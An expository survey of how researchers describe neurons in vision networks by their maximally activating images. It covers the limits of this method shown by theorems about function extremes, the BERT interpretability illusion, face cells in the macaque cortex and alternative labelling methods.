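# Maximally activating images as descriptions of what a neuron does: their limits when neurons combine nonlinearly and act differently in different contexts

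## Neurons and the images that activate them most

An artificial neural network for vision turns the pixels of an image, layer by layer, into an output, such as a probability for each of a thousand object classes. The layers consist of neurons, or units, each of which outputs one number. Training sets the connections between neurons, and no engineer decides what a particular neuron should stand for, so researchers have to find out afterwards. One of the most common methods is to collect the images to which a neuron responds most strongly and describe the neuron by what those images share. If they all show snow, researchers call it a snow neuron. Some researchers then use such descriptions to steer the network, forcing the neuron on or off and expecting more or less snow. They are inferring what the neuron does from what excites it, and this inference can fail in several ways.

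### What a neuron computes

A neuron receives the outputs of neurons in the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products (usually with a constant, the bias) and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. The resulting number is its activation. A common choice of nonlinear function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive sums as they are and turns negative ones into zero:

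ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

*Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives a small example in which the previous layer outputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. A neuron with weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 adds 0.068, −0.008 and 0.606, so its activation is 0.666. Another neuron in the same layer has weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92. Its sum is about −3.02, so its activation is 0. A sum of −0.1 would also have given 0, so later layers receive no information about the difference between the two sums.

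A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights across the whole image, producing a map with one number for each position. Some researchers call this map a channel and use "neuron" for a single position in it. More commonly, researchers call the whole channel a neuron and reduce its map to one number per image, often by averaging.

A neuron's response profile is the full set of its activations over all relevant inputs, including low and moderate ones. Its selectivity is narrower and covers only which inputs it responds to. Meta AI (2020) describes the popular form of this idea, "class selectivity", using the example of a neuron that activates for images of cats but not for other kinds of image, and attributes the idea's wide use partly to how intuitive it is. Output effect, by contrast, is the change in the network's output when someone changes the neuron's activation and holds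 the input fixed.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) defines a neuron's selectivity and its effect on the output as two separate functions. The first takes an image and returns the neuron's activation. The second takes a value for the neuron, keeps the rest of its layer at the activations the image produced, and returns the network's output. The paper argues that an ideal explanation would cover both, perhaps with a different description for each. Strongly activating images are direct evidence about only the first function.

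### From the cat's cortex to gradient ascent

The habit of describing a neuron by the stimulus that activates it most comes from neurophysiology. In 1958, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had been recording from a cell in a cat's visual cortex for hours with little success. When they slid a black dot into their instrument, the cell "went off like a machine gun", in Hubel's words (quoted in *The life of the cortical column*). They published systematic results in *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex* (Hubel and Wiesel, 1959), which covered 24 cats and 45 cells that they had studied closely for two to nine hours each. One cell fired strongly in response to a narrow vertical slit of light but not at all when the slit was horizontal. It also did not respond to a large spot of light covering its entire receptive field, the patch of retina from which light could influence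 it.

They explained the cell's preference for an upright slit by mapping where light excited the cell and where it suppressed firing. The map showed an upright excitatory strip with inhibitory areas on both sides. An upright slit lights the strip and misses the inhibitory areas, while a flat slit lights a little of the strip and more of the inhibitory areas, so the effects cancel. Much of the later work on artificial neurons identified the preferred stimulus without making such a map.

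*Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) brought the idea to deep networks and described the two methods researchers still use to obtain maximally activating images. The simpler method is to run a dataset through the network, rank the images by how strongly they activate the neuron, and keep the top few. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) applies this method, in two lines of pseudocode, to the image half of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019), a survey, describes keeping the top nine images as common practice and lists problems with it. The dataset may lack the most informative images. A photograph of a bird on a branch doesn't show whether the bird or the branch activates the neuron. And if the neuron responds to several kinds of image,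 all nine may be of the same kind.

The alternative is to make the image. Erhan and colleagues posed this as an optimisation problem, where a(x) is the neuron's activation on image x:

x* = arg max a(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

The constraint fixes the overall size of the pixel values, so that the search cannot raise the activation just by increasing the contrast. The search starts from random noise and computes the gradient, which gives the direction to change each pixel to raise the activation. It changes the pixels slightly in that direction, rescales their values to the permitted overall size, and repeats until the activation hardly grows. The network's weights stay fixed throughout. Researchers call this procedure activation maximisation or feature visualisation.

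Networks were small in 2009, and Erhan and colleagues trained theirs on handwritten digits and on patches of natural images 12 pixels wide. For a given neuron, searches from nine random starting points mostly led to roughly the same pattern, and the patterns mostly excited their own neuron much more than others. With patches 20 pixels wide, the search no longer led to a single pattern. They claimed only that the pattern that excites a unit most "could be a good first-order representation" of what it does.

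*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied the approach to convolutional image classifiers, where a problem that had been a nuisance in earlier work became the main technical difficulty. Without further constraints, gradient ascent tends to produce high-frequency noise. Nguyen and colleagues show one such image, which the classifier labels "bell pepper" although a person would see nothing in it. The remedy is to penalise unnatural images by maximising a(x) − R(x), where R grows as the image looks less like a normal picture. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced several such penalties that together gave much clearer pictures.

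*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) sorts the constraints on the search for maximally activating images into three families. Some penalise or blur away high frequencies. Others shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns robust to these changes survive. The strongest restrict the search to images that a separately trained model considers realistic. The paper's own images took 2,560 steps each, with shifts of up to 16 pixels and rotations of up to five degrees. Every constraint has drawbacks, and those of the trained models of realism are the most serious. Their results look most like photographs, but it is hard to tell which parts come from the network under study and which from the model of realism.

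Olah and colleagues were clear about what synthesis buys. It can separate what causes a neuron to activate from what merely tends to appear alongside the cause. They were just as clear that it usually yields a single, extremely positive example, whereas a dataset lets one look across the whole range of activations. One neuron's synthesised image seemed to show the top of a dog's head, eyes included. When they asked the optimiser for several images that differed from one another, some had no eyes, and fur texture became the better description. Among the dataset images that activated the neuron was a spoon with a fur-like colour and texture. (Whether synthesised images are reliable evidence at all later became a dispute of its own.)

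### Turning images into words

A person can look at nine images and guess what they share, but a network has thousands of neurons, so the guessing has to be automated. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) treated each neuron as a crude detector and measured what it detects. They assembled Broden, a dataset of images in which people had labelled objects, parts, materials, textures and other concepts, mostly pixel by pixel. For each neuron, they found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the dataset. They then compared the image regions where the neuron exceeds that level with the regions labelled for each concept. The score for a concept is intersection over union, which is the total area across the dataset that both sets of regions cover, divided by the total area that either covers. The neuron is named after its highest-scoring concept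 if the score is above 0.04.

That threshold is low. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticizes the lack of justification for it and points out that only a small fraction of neurons meet it, even in the network with the most interpretable neurons. Bau and colleagues had already reported that changing the threshold changes how many neurons count as detectors but leaves the ranking of networks stable.

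For neurons that people could interpret in the last convolutional layer of one scene classifier, human raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the descriptions written by humans. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. The raters judged each label against the 15 image patches that activated the neuron most, so the test measures how well the labels fit those patches, not how the neuron responds to other images.

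The same work contains the best early argument for studying single neurons rather than arbitrary mixtures of them. Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the space of a layer's activations, so that each new axis was a mixture of the original neurons. A network can compute exactly the same outputs from the rotated layer, but in the network they tested, the number of distinct concepts that matched an axis fell by 80%.

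Methods that choose from a fixed list of concepts cannot describe a neuron whose concept is not on the list. MILAN, introduced in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), writes free text instead. It represents a neuron by 15 top images, masked to show only the regions of strong activation. A captioning model, trained on descriptions of some 20,000 neurons by three human annotators each, then searches for a phrase that is likely given these regions but unlikely as a description of neurons in general. The second condition works against phrases vague enough to fit any neuron. One neuron described this way responded to patches of grass near animals but not to grass without animals. The paper acknowledges that such image regions "do not completely characterize the neuron's function in the broader network", but defends using them because earlier researchers had put them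 to practical use.

Labelling methods have since become more careful and require fewer resources. *LINE* (2026) uses a large language model to find labels iteratively, with no extra training. But different methods still produce different kinds of words. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) compared Network Dissection with a CLIP-based method on the same network and dataset. Network Dissection tended to give concrete concepts, while the CLIP-based method produced terms such as "fostering" and "bibliographic".

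Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026) write in *Contrastive Semantic Projection* that most methods for labeling neurons still start from the top images alone. As a result, a neuron that responds to cartons can be labeled "cat" because cats like to sit in cartons. The paper's method pairs each top image with a very similar one on which the neuron's activation is below its average, then asks a model what the top images contain that the others lack. Adding the paired images, which a top-nine list leaves out, made the labels more specific and better at predicting the neurons' activations.

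Neuroscientists have meanwhile adopted the automated version of this method. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) describes neurons from two visual areas of the macaque brain in words. It uses digital twins, which are networks trained to predict a recorded neuron's response to any image. In one of the areas, V4, images generated from the descriptions drove 96.1% of neurons above the 95th percentile of their responses to natural images. The descriptions are based on each neuron's low-activating images as well as its high-activating ones.

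### Intervening on a neuron, and replacing it

A neuron's label is a claim about which inputs activate it, and testing how the neuron affects the network's output requires an intervention. The simplest intervention is ablation, which *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) defines as replacing a neuron's activation with 0 and measuring the change in the network's output. Feucht and Bau report a well-known case in which removing a single "snow" neuron from a scene classifier lowered its accuracy on ski resorts by 9–10%.

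Clamping, which forces the neuron to a chosen value whatever the image, is more general than setting it to zero. Erhan and colleagues used the word in 2009, when they clamped a unit to 1 in an image-generating network and looked at its output.

Single neurons may also be the wrong thing to label. Olah and colleagues found a neuron that responded to two types of animal face and to the bodies of cars. A leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons, so each feature is spread over several neurons and each neuron takes part in several features. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes this linearly. Every feature has a direction in the space of activations, and the layer's state is the sum of these directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. A comment under the forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*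 suggests another explanation, that images which seem unrelated may share a simple concept the researcher does not know, such as entropy for someone who has never studied thermodynamics.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to undo the overlap. An SAE is a second network trained to reconstruct a layer's activations from a large set of elements, only a few of which are active at once. Each element's direction is called an SAE feature. In a small pilot comparison of 100 neurons with 100 SAE features, *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) found the features substantially more interpretable; the neurons met its standard only 28% of the time. But researchers commonly describe SAE features by their top images too, so switching from neurons to features does not by itself resolve the objections to that method.

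### The argument against reading function off the images

Miao and Matveev (2025), in *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, state the working assumption behind describing neurons by their maximally activating images. They write that each neuron extracts a certain feature, so an input that maximally activates the neuron makes that feature visible. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* takes the opposing view that neither activation maximisation nor Network Dissection reveals whether a unit plays the functional role of the concept. To find out, one would remove the unit and see what the network could no longer do.

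1. Maximally activating images show only the top of the response profile. This much is true by construction. Fifteen images from a collection the size of ImageNet, with its 1.2 million, leave the neuron's behaviour on all the others unrecorded. It matters only if the neuron does something different there.

2. The network uses the neuron together with others, and combines them nonlinearly. *Unified Dynamics of Training, Learning, and Inference in Neural Networks* (2026) gives a minimal example, a neuron that computes ReLU(2x₁ + x₂). With inputs of −1 and 1, the first input alone yields 0, the second alone yields 1, and the two together yield 0. The interaction, meaning the part of the joint effect that is not the sum of the separate effects, is −1. With inputs of 1 and 1 it is zero.

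3. Selectivity does not fix output effect. A neuron's responses to images depend on the weights leading into it, and its effect on the output depends on the weights leading out. In a network that runs in one direction from input to output, someone could reverse the sign of every outgoing weight, and the neuron's maximally activating images would stay exactly as they were.

4. Output effect varies with context. In the example just given, switching on the second input adds 1 when the first is off and nothing when the first is at −1. Feucht and Bau mention a larger case, an image-generating network in which activating "door" neurons adds doors in plausible places but not in the sky.

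These four premises imply that a neuron's maximally activating images can give a wrong description of its function in the network. Clamping a neuron on the basis of those images can also misfire, since the clamp imposes a value on images where the neuron would never have reached it and where the activations of other neurons do not match. The premises show only that these failures can happen, so a defender of the method may accept them and answer that in trained networks the top images are usually a good enough guide. The snow neuron supports this answer, because its label came from the regions that activated it most, and removing it hurt the network's performance on ski resorts.

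## What a function's maximum reveals about the rest of it

A neuron is a function of the image, and its maximally activating image is the point where that function is highest. Without knowing more about the function, we can infer little from that point about its values elsewhere. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) formalised this familiar mathematical fact in theorems about feature visualisation and tested whether an ordinary network processes visualisations the way it processes photographs.

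Three functions of a number x between 0 and 1 illustrate the difficulty. Each function represents a neuron, and x represents the brightness of a one-pixel image.

| Neuron | Activation at x = 0 | At x = 0.5 | At x = 1 | Share of inputs with activation above 0.5 | Average activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| x²⁰ | 0 | about 0.000001 | 1 | 3.4% | 0.05 |
| 1 − (1 − x)²⁰ | 0 | about 0.999999 | 1 | 96.6% | 0.95 |

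All three neurons have the same minimum activation, at input 0, and the same maximum, at input 1. Someone who sees only these extremes cannot tell the neuron that is silent for almost every input from the one that is almost always fully active, even though their activations differ by more than 0.9 on 78% of the inputs. Picking top images from a dataset would not help either. All three functions increase with the input, so ranking a thousand evenly spaced inputs by activation gives the same top nine for each neuron.

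### The theorems

In the general version, an image is a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour value of each pixel, and f(x) is the neuron's activation on image x, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The user receives four items:

Φ(f) = (x_min, x_max, f_min, f_max)

For a neuron's function f, Φ(f) consists of the images with the lowest and highest activation, along with those two activations. In practice, researchers usually have less information, because gradient ascent can stop at a local peak and many studies never look for the minimum. The user applies a decoder D, which can be any rule for turning these four items into a guess about the whole function. The error is the largest gap between the guess and the true function over all possible images, written ‖f − D(Φ(f))‖∞.

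Proposition 1 states what a user can achieve with no effort. Guess the value halfway between f_min and f_max for every image, and the error is never more than half the range:

‖f − D(Φ(f))‖∞ ≤ (f_max − f_min) / 2

This guess ignores x_min and x_max, the two images that feature visualisation exists to supply. Theorem 1 states that the images do not improve the guarantee. For every decoder D and every function f in the class under study, the class contains another function f′ with exactly the same extremes, Φ(f′) = Φ(f), for which

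‖f′ − D(Φ(f′))‖∞ ≥ (f′_max − f′_min) / 2

The proof needs only two functions, and one input dimension is enough to illustrate it. Going from x_min to x_max, the first function stays at its minimum until the halfway point and then rises to its maximum. The second reaches the same maximum by the halfway point and stays there, so the two differ by the full range at that point. The user has the same four items for both functions and must make the same guess, which will be wrong by at least half the range for one of them.

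One might settle for less and ask only whether f(x) is nearer the maximum or the minimum. Theorem 2 rules out a guarantee here too. Let m be the halfway value, (f_max + f_min) / 2, and let 1[…] equal 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false. For every D and every f there is again an f′ with the same extremes such that

‖1[f′ > m] − 1[D(Φ(f′)) > m]‖∞ ≥ 1[f_max ≠ f_min]

Unless the function is constant, there is a function with the same extremes and an image on which the decoder picks the wrong side. The pair of functions from the previous proof also proves this, because at the halfway point one is at its minimum and the other is at its maximum.

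Geirhos and colleagues worked through a range of assumptions that a user might be able to make about f:

| What the user knows about f | Can the extremes guarantee f(x), exactly or within a chosen error? | Can they guarantee which extreme f(x) is nearer? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a black box) | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a neural network trained to minimise a loss | No | No |
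| Its steepness never exceeds a known limit L | No | Only if L is small |
| It consists of straight pieces | No | No |
| It is monotonic | No | No |
| It is convex | No | No |
| It is affine, with two or more inputs | No | No |
| It is affine, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

A "no" means that, apart from a few special cases, each function in the class has a counterpart with the same extremes. A decoder can still be right about one of the two, but it can then be badly wrong about the other.

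Knowing that f is a neural network doesn't help, because the two functions in the proof are piecewise linear and a large enough ReLU network can compute any such function exactly. Knowing that f is monotonic (its activation never falls as the inputs rise, or never rises as they do) doesn't help either, because the functions in the proof and all three in the worked example are monotonic.

Knowing that a function is convex adds almost nothing to the guarantee. It does exclude 1 − (1 − x)²⁰, because the graph of a convex function never rises above a straight line drawn between two of its points. For convex functions, Geirhos and colleagues prove only that the error can reach a quarter of the range, instead of a half. But a quarter is a lower bound on the worst-case error, and the worked example already exceeds it. Both x and x²⁰ are convex, and near x = 0.85 they differ by 0.81, so any decoder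 is off by at least 0.40 for one of them. With higher powers of x, that figure approaches a half, the same as without convexity.

An affine function is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. With one input, its graph is a straight line, so its minimum and maximum points determine the whole function. With two inputs, they may not. For example, when each input ranges from 0 to 1, the functions 0.9x₁ − 0.1x₂ + 0.1 and 0.1x₁ − 0.9x₂ + 0.9 both have a minimum of 0 at (0, 1) and a maximum of 1 at (1, 0), but at (1, 1) the first equals 0.9 and the second 0.1. This happens because limiting each pixel separately puts the extremes of an affine function at corners of the permitted region, and the location of a corner shows whether each weight is positive or negative but not how large it is.

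The original formulation of activation maximisation, by Erhan and colleagues, limited the overall size of the image instead, which changes the answer for affine functions. Among all images of a fixed size ρ, the one that maximises w·x + b points in the same direction as the weights w, so it shows their relative sizes. The function's maximum and minimum values then give the scale of the weights and the constant b. Geirhos and colleagues note this exception. It applies to a first-layer neuron before its ReLU, which computes an affine function of the pixels, but not to neurons in deeper layers, which people most want to describe, because they are not affine in the pixels.

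### From a guarantee to a typical network

These worst-case results establish that misleading counterparts exist in each class, but they do not show how often training produces one. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge this and leave it as an open problem, since solving it would require a much better account of which functions gradient descent tends to find. The counterexamples are about as simple as functions get, so there is no obvious reason why training would avoid them. Geirhos and colleagues also built networks whose visualisations mislead while their behaviour on photographs hardly changes.

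The row for trained networks is weaker than it looks, because Geirhos and colleagues count a function as trained if it minimises the loss on some data distribution, which may differ between f and its counterpart. The theorem therefore covers a user who knows only that the network was trained on some data. No theorem here covers a user who knows more, such as that the network was trained on ImageNet. How much this extra knowledge helps with a hidden neuron is uncertain, because the training labels constrain the network's output but leave its hidden layers much less constrained.

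People shown the images that activate a neuron most and least guess better than chance which of two photographs activates it more. Geirhos and colleagues say this doesn't contradict their argument, because a guessing rule can happen to suit the neurons tested. They add that an observer who does well on some functions would do badly on others. That is true across the whole class of functions, but if training rarely produces those other functions, the observer will rarely encounter them.

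The theory suggests a testable prediction that people should find simpler functions easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues took 84 neurons from Inception-V1, a convolutional image classifier from the mid-2010s, for which human interpretability scores already existed. Starting from photographs that strongly activated each neuron, they ran the optimiser and measured how sharply the gradient turned from one step to the next. Neurons whose paths were straighter at the start were somewhat more interpretable (a rank correlation of −0.36 between the angle and the score). When they measured straightness over the whole path, the correlation was close to zero (0.02). They call the evidence preliminary, which is fair because only one of the two measures supports the prediction.

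Theorem 1's standard is also too strict to single out maxima. It is the worst error on any possible image, including the coloured static that makes up most of the space and that nobody will ever feed to the network. Measurements of the neuron on a million random photographs would fail this standard too, because a black-box function can do anything between the measured points. The weakness specific to maxima appears only under a less strict standard, based on the neuron's behaviour on typical images. If we draw a hundred random inputs for each of the three functions in the worked example, on average about 50, 3 and 97 of them will give an activation above 0.5, so a random sample distinguishes neurons that look identical from their top nine inputs.

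*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* turns the advantage of random sampling into a guarantee about labels. Treat the neuron as on or off and a label as present or absent, and score the label by the share of images on which the two agree. If a researcher draws n images at random and considers a fixed list of |C| labels, then with probability at least 1 − δ the measured agreement is close to the true agreement for every label on the list, within

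√( log(2|C|/δ) / 2n )

With 10,000 images, 1,000 labels and δ = 0.05, the error bound is about 0.023. This makes the method look slightly better than it is, because a neuron that is on for 5% of images agrees 95% of the time with a label that never applies. Intersection over union, the score used in Network Dissection, avoids this problem, but it counts only the images where the neuron is on or the concept is present. If 500 of the 10,000 qualify, the error bound grows to about 0.10. This is still a guarantee about a black-box neuron, and it depends on drawing the images at random. The top nine images can't provide a comparable guarantee, because researchers choose them for being unusual.

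*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* proposes to stop describing a neuron or feature by a single best image, and to describe it by how it reshapes the distribution of natural images. If p(x) is the probability of a natural image, the new distribution is

q(x) = p(x) · exp(β f(x)) / Z

where β sets how strongly activation counts and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Of all distributions with at least a given average activation, this one stays closest to natural images, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. It also depends on the whole function. Apply it to the worked example with evenly spread inputs and β = 3, and the share of samples above x = 0.9 rises from 10% to 27% for x, to 35% for x²⁰ and only to 11% for 1 − (1 − x)²⁰. So samples from q can distinguish neurons that share a maximum.

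The same paper criticizes choosing every image above a cut-off, which is close to what a top-images list does. High activations are rare, so most of the chosen images are only just above the cut-off, and moving it slightly can change much of the selection. The paper's remedy is to sample from q, but this requires a diffusion model that has learned what natural images look like, so it has the usual drawback of trained models of realism.

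### How a network processes its own visualisations

The theorems apply to any function, but experiments are needed to show whether the visualisations of an actual, unmanipulated network have much to do with how it processes photographs. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on Inception-V1. They used the last layer, where each unit stands for one class, so it is known what the unit should respond to. They reasoned that if a visualisation of the "cat" unit explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same neurons on its way through the network as photographs of cats do.

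For each layer they compared the activations that two images produce, using Spearman's rank correlation. This is 1 if both images put all the layer's values in the same order from strongest to weakest, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. They averaged it over pairs of photographs from the same class (S_same), over pairs from different classes (S_diff), and over pairs of one photograph and one visualisation of its class (S_vis). They then put the last average on a scale set by the other two:

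score = (S_vis − S_diff) / (S_same − S_diff)

A score of 1 means that the visualisation of a class resembles photographs of that class as much as they resemble one another. A score of 0 means it resembles them no more than photographs of different classes, such as pizzas and aeroplanes, resemble each other. Comparing every pair of images in all 138 layers and sub-layers would have taken an estimated 1,800 years or so. The study therefore used ten random classes with ten visualisations each, compared only a fraction of the possible pairs, and left out photographs that the network misclassified.

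The score stayed near 0 through about the first two thirds of the layers, then rose in the last third. Two other measures of similarity followed the same pattern.

A reviewer suggested that the visualisations might score badly only because they are unlike anything in the training data. Geirhos and colleagues reran the baselines with two other collections of photographs, one of which, NINCO, contains only objects that belong to no ImageNet class. In all but the last few layers of the network, photographs of the same unfamiliar class still resembled one another far more than visualisations resembled ImageNet photographs. Unfamiliarity alone therefore does not explain the result unless visualisations are much further from the training data than NINCO is, which Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge may well be the case.

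They conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. This is broader than the evidence, which covers only last-layer units in one network and visualisations made with the method of Olah and colleagues. The test did not include neurons in the middle of the network, which have fewer layers before them. The correlation also covers positions as well as channels (802,816 values in the largest layer), so a standard visualisation, which often repeats a motif across the picture, could score as less similar because it activates the right channels in the wrong places. Photographs of one class also vary in layout, though less, so this probably explains only part of the gap.

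The results depend heavily on the visualisation method. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) repeated the comparison with images optimised from a photograph instead of noise. The optimiser increases the chosen activation, with a penalty that grows as the image's activations in an earlier layer move away from those of the original photograph. Conventional visualisations again did poorly, but the accentuated images were more similar to photographs of the class than those photographs were to one another. This is partly because the penalty favours the same similarity that the test measures. Without the penalty, the images became more like conventional visualisations.

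In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) gave class visualisations back to the network used to generate them and recorded which class it assigned. ResNet50, a standard classifier, put only 21% of the images from one common method and 29% of those from another in the intended class. Across five networks, the figures for these two methods ranged from 9% to 66%. An image optimised to activate one unit strongly can activate another even more strongly, which is a small example of how little one maximum reveals about the rest of a network's behaviour.

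One alternative to maximisation adjusts the image until its activations in several earlier layers have the same distribution as those from real reference images. ResNet50 classified 99.9% of the resulting images correctly. The reference images for a class are photographs of that class, but for a hidden neuron they are the image patches that activate it most. The generated image can therefore be no more representative than those patches.

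Top dataset images pass the similarity test without such repair because they are photographs. Geirhos and colleagues note this and add that their theorems extend to these images, since two simple functions can share their five or ten highest points and still differ nearby. An image can also pass the test without showing which feature the neuron responds to. If every cow in the training data stands on grass, a realistic picture of a cow in a meadow would pass even for a neuron that responds only to the grass.

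## Responses below the maximum

Sorting a neuron's activations from lowest to highest gives a curve of its response profile, in which the top nine images are the last nine points. Several groups have measured the rest of the curve in artificial networks and in the visual cortex of monkeys and mice. In these measurements, artificial and biological neurons differ most at the low end.

### More than one kind of preferred image

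An output neuron for the class "grocery store" has to respond both to rows of fruit and to a shopfront seen from a car park. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) called such different kinds of image "facets" and pointed out that gradient ascent tends to blend them into one picture with unnatural colours and jumbled fragments.

Their remedy mainly changes the starting image. They took the roughly 1,300 training photographs of a class and recorded each photograph's 4,096 activations in a late layer of the network, a variant of the 2012 classifier AlexNet. They compressed these to two numbers per photograph, so that similar photographs lay close together on a map, and divided the map into ten clusters. For each cluster they averaged the 15 photographs nearest its centre and started gradient ascent from the blurred average. The grocery store neuron yielded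 separate pictures of produce, a cashier and the outside of a shop, and the bow-tie neuron yielded cats wearing bow ties. For some of the grocery pictures, the network assigned a higher probability to custard apple or fig than to grocery store.

Hidden neurons don't correspond to a class, so for these the researchers clustered the 1,000 images, out of 50,000, that activated the neuron most. They concluded that neurons in every layer have several facets and that neurons in higher layers have more. But the method can't count facets, because the researcher chooses the number of clusters and the algorithm will find that many in any set of images. For class neurons, the clusters also come from photographs that people had given the same label, so they reflect variety in the class as well as in what the neuron responds to. The pictures still show that very different images can activate the same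 neuron, and that the starting point of the search affects which of them a researcher sees.

Neurons in the brain can also respond strongly to images outside the category they are named for. Face cells in the macaque's inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late stage of visual processing, fire more for faces than for other objects, so their top photographs would show faces. Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, looked for other images that excite these cells as strongly. A generative network produced images, the researchers recorded a cell's responses, and a search algorithm used those responses to produce the next set of images. One cell fired 26 spikes per second above its background rate for human faces and 64 for images evolved this way. Across face cells, evolved images were about as effective as faces.

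When people were asked to describe an image evolved for a face cell in one word, they answered "monkey" 14% of the time, "dog" 5% and "face" 4%. Monkeys and dogs also have faces, so the 4% figure understates how much the images resembled faces. When choosing among five categories, people picked "face" more often for these images than for images evolved for other cells. The generator's painterly style does not explain why so few people answered "face", because people still recognised photographs of faces that the researchers had converted to that style. Bardon and colleagues conclude that face cells respond to visual features that faces usually have, rather than to faces as a category.

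*Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* compared objects in which people tend to see a face, such as a suitably arranged set of holes, with ordinary objects that people had rated as equally face-like. Face cells responded slightly more to the objects with illusory faces, so human ratings of "faceness" do not fully account for the cells' activity. In *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face*, objects that were not faces activated face cells only when the objects appeared above a body.

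### The same neuron in different collections

A researcher can also get different top examples by changing the collection. The best-known demonstration is *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), which studied BERT, a 2018 language model that can represent a sentence as 768 numbers. The researchers treated each number as the activation of a neuron and read the ten sentences with the highest values. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a collection of Quora questions were about what a particular song means. Those from Wikipedia began with a date and described an event, and those from novels described characters taking a document or a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase or a coat. Someone with only one of these collections could have named the neuron with some confidence.

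To find out how common this is, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were top sentences or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80% of the top sets and 14% of the random sets, so the patterns in the top sentences were mostly real. But the patterns changed with the collection the sentences came from, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four collections. Arbitrary mixtures of neurons looked just as meaningful as single neurons, with patterns in 82% of their sets.

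Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, and each collection of sentences occupies its own region. The sentences farthest out in any direction are often neighbours, so they resemble one another whether or not the direction represents anything. A different collection has a different group of neighbouring sentences at its edge. Annotators' readiness to see patterns also contributes to the illusion.

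Some neurons have a stable relation to particular words. The researchers sorted the sentences of each collection into five bands by activation and counted how often common words appeared in each band. Within a single collection, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily from band to band for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs. Only 1.9% of pairs showed this pattern in all four collections, still far more than expected by chance. This test uses sentences from the whole range of activations. The researchers expect such stable directions to be hard to find from the top sentences alone, because a sentence involves many concepts and the top ten may share the wrong one.

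The illusion may be weaker in vision networks. Bau and colleagues found that rotating a layer's axes removed most of the matches with human concepts, whereas in BERT random mixtures of neurons did as well as individual neurons. For language models, *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) gives two reasons why its results may avoid the illusion. Each neuron it covers promotes one particular next word, which should make the neuron more consistent, and the text comes from a deliberately varied collection. The paper notes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reaches its maximum only in one type of text.

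Something similar happens in face cells. In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, researchers estimated the direction in a space of image features along which each cell's response rises, once using faces and once using other objects. The two directions were the same at first, but about 100 milliseconds after the image appeared, the direction for faces changed and was no longer correlated with the direction for objects. A profile measured on objects would therefore poorly describe how the cell distinguishes one face from another.

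### The middle of the range

Many labelling methods use no more than about a hundred images per neuron. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) gives a neuron the word that best fits its top 100 images according to CLIP. In an appendix, Oikarinen and Weng also examined images further down the ranking, sampling at random from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5% for the most interpretable neurons of two image classifiers. The labels matched the images from the top 0.1% quite well. In the wider samples, many images showed different things that were only slightly related to the label. Labels for colours held up better than labels for high-level concepts.

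Oikarinen and Weng note that their collection contains few images of each high-level concept, which makes this result less surprising. ImageNet's validation set, for example, has 50 photographs of each of its 1,000 classes, or 0.1% of the total. Even for a perfect detector of one class, 90% of the top 1% of images would have to show something else. Whether a neuron has a second role depends on how strongly it responds to the other images and on whether the rest of the network uses these responses, so a poor match lower down does not prove that it has one.

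Two years later, the same researchers investigated both questions in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*. They divided the range from zero to a neuron's highest activation into eight equal bands and recorded which classes of image fell into each. In the last block of ResNet-50, neuron 140 responded to birds across most of its range, though to different birds at different levels. Neuron 136 responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. Methods based on top images missed the dogs. (Sled dogs may connect the two roles, but the label "snow" would not lead anyone to expect a response to dogs in general.)

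They therefore describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts:

predicted activation = w₁ · P(concept 1) + w₂ · P(concept 2) + …

P is the probability that the concept is present in the image. A fitting procedure chooses up to ten concepts and sets their weights to match the neuron's activations on all the images in the training sample. A neuron like 136 can then have a large weight for skis and a smaller one for dogs.

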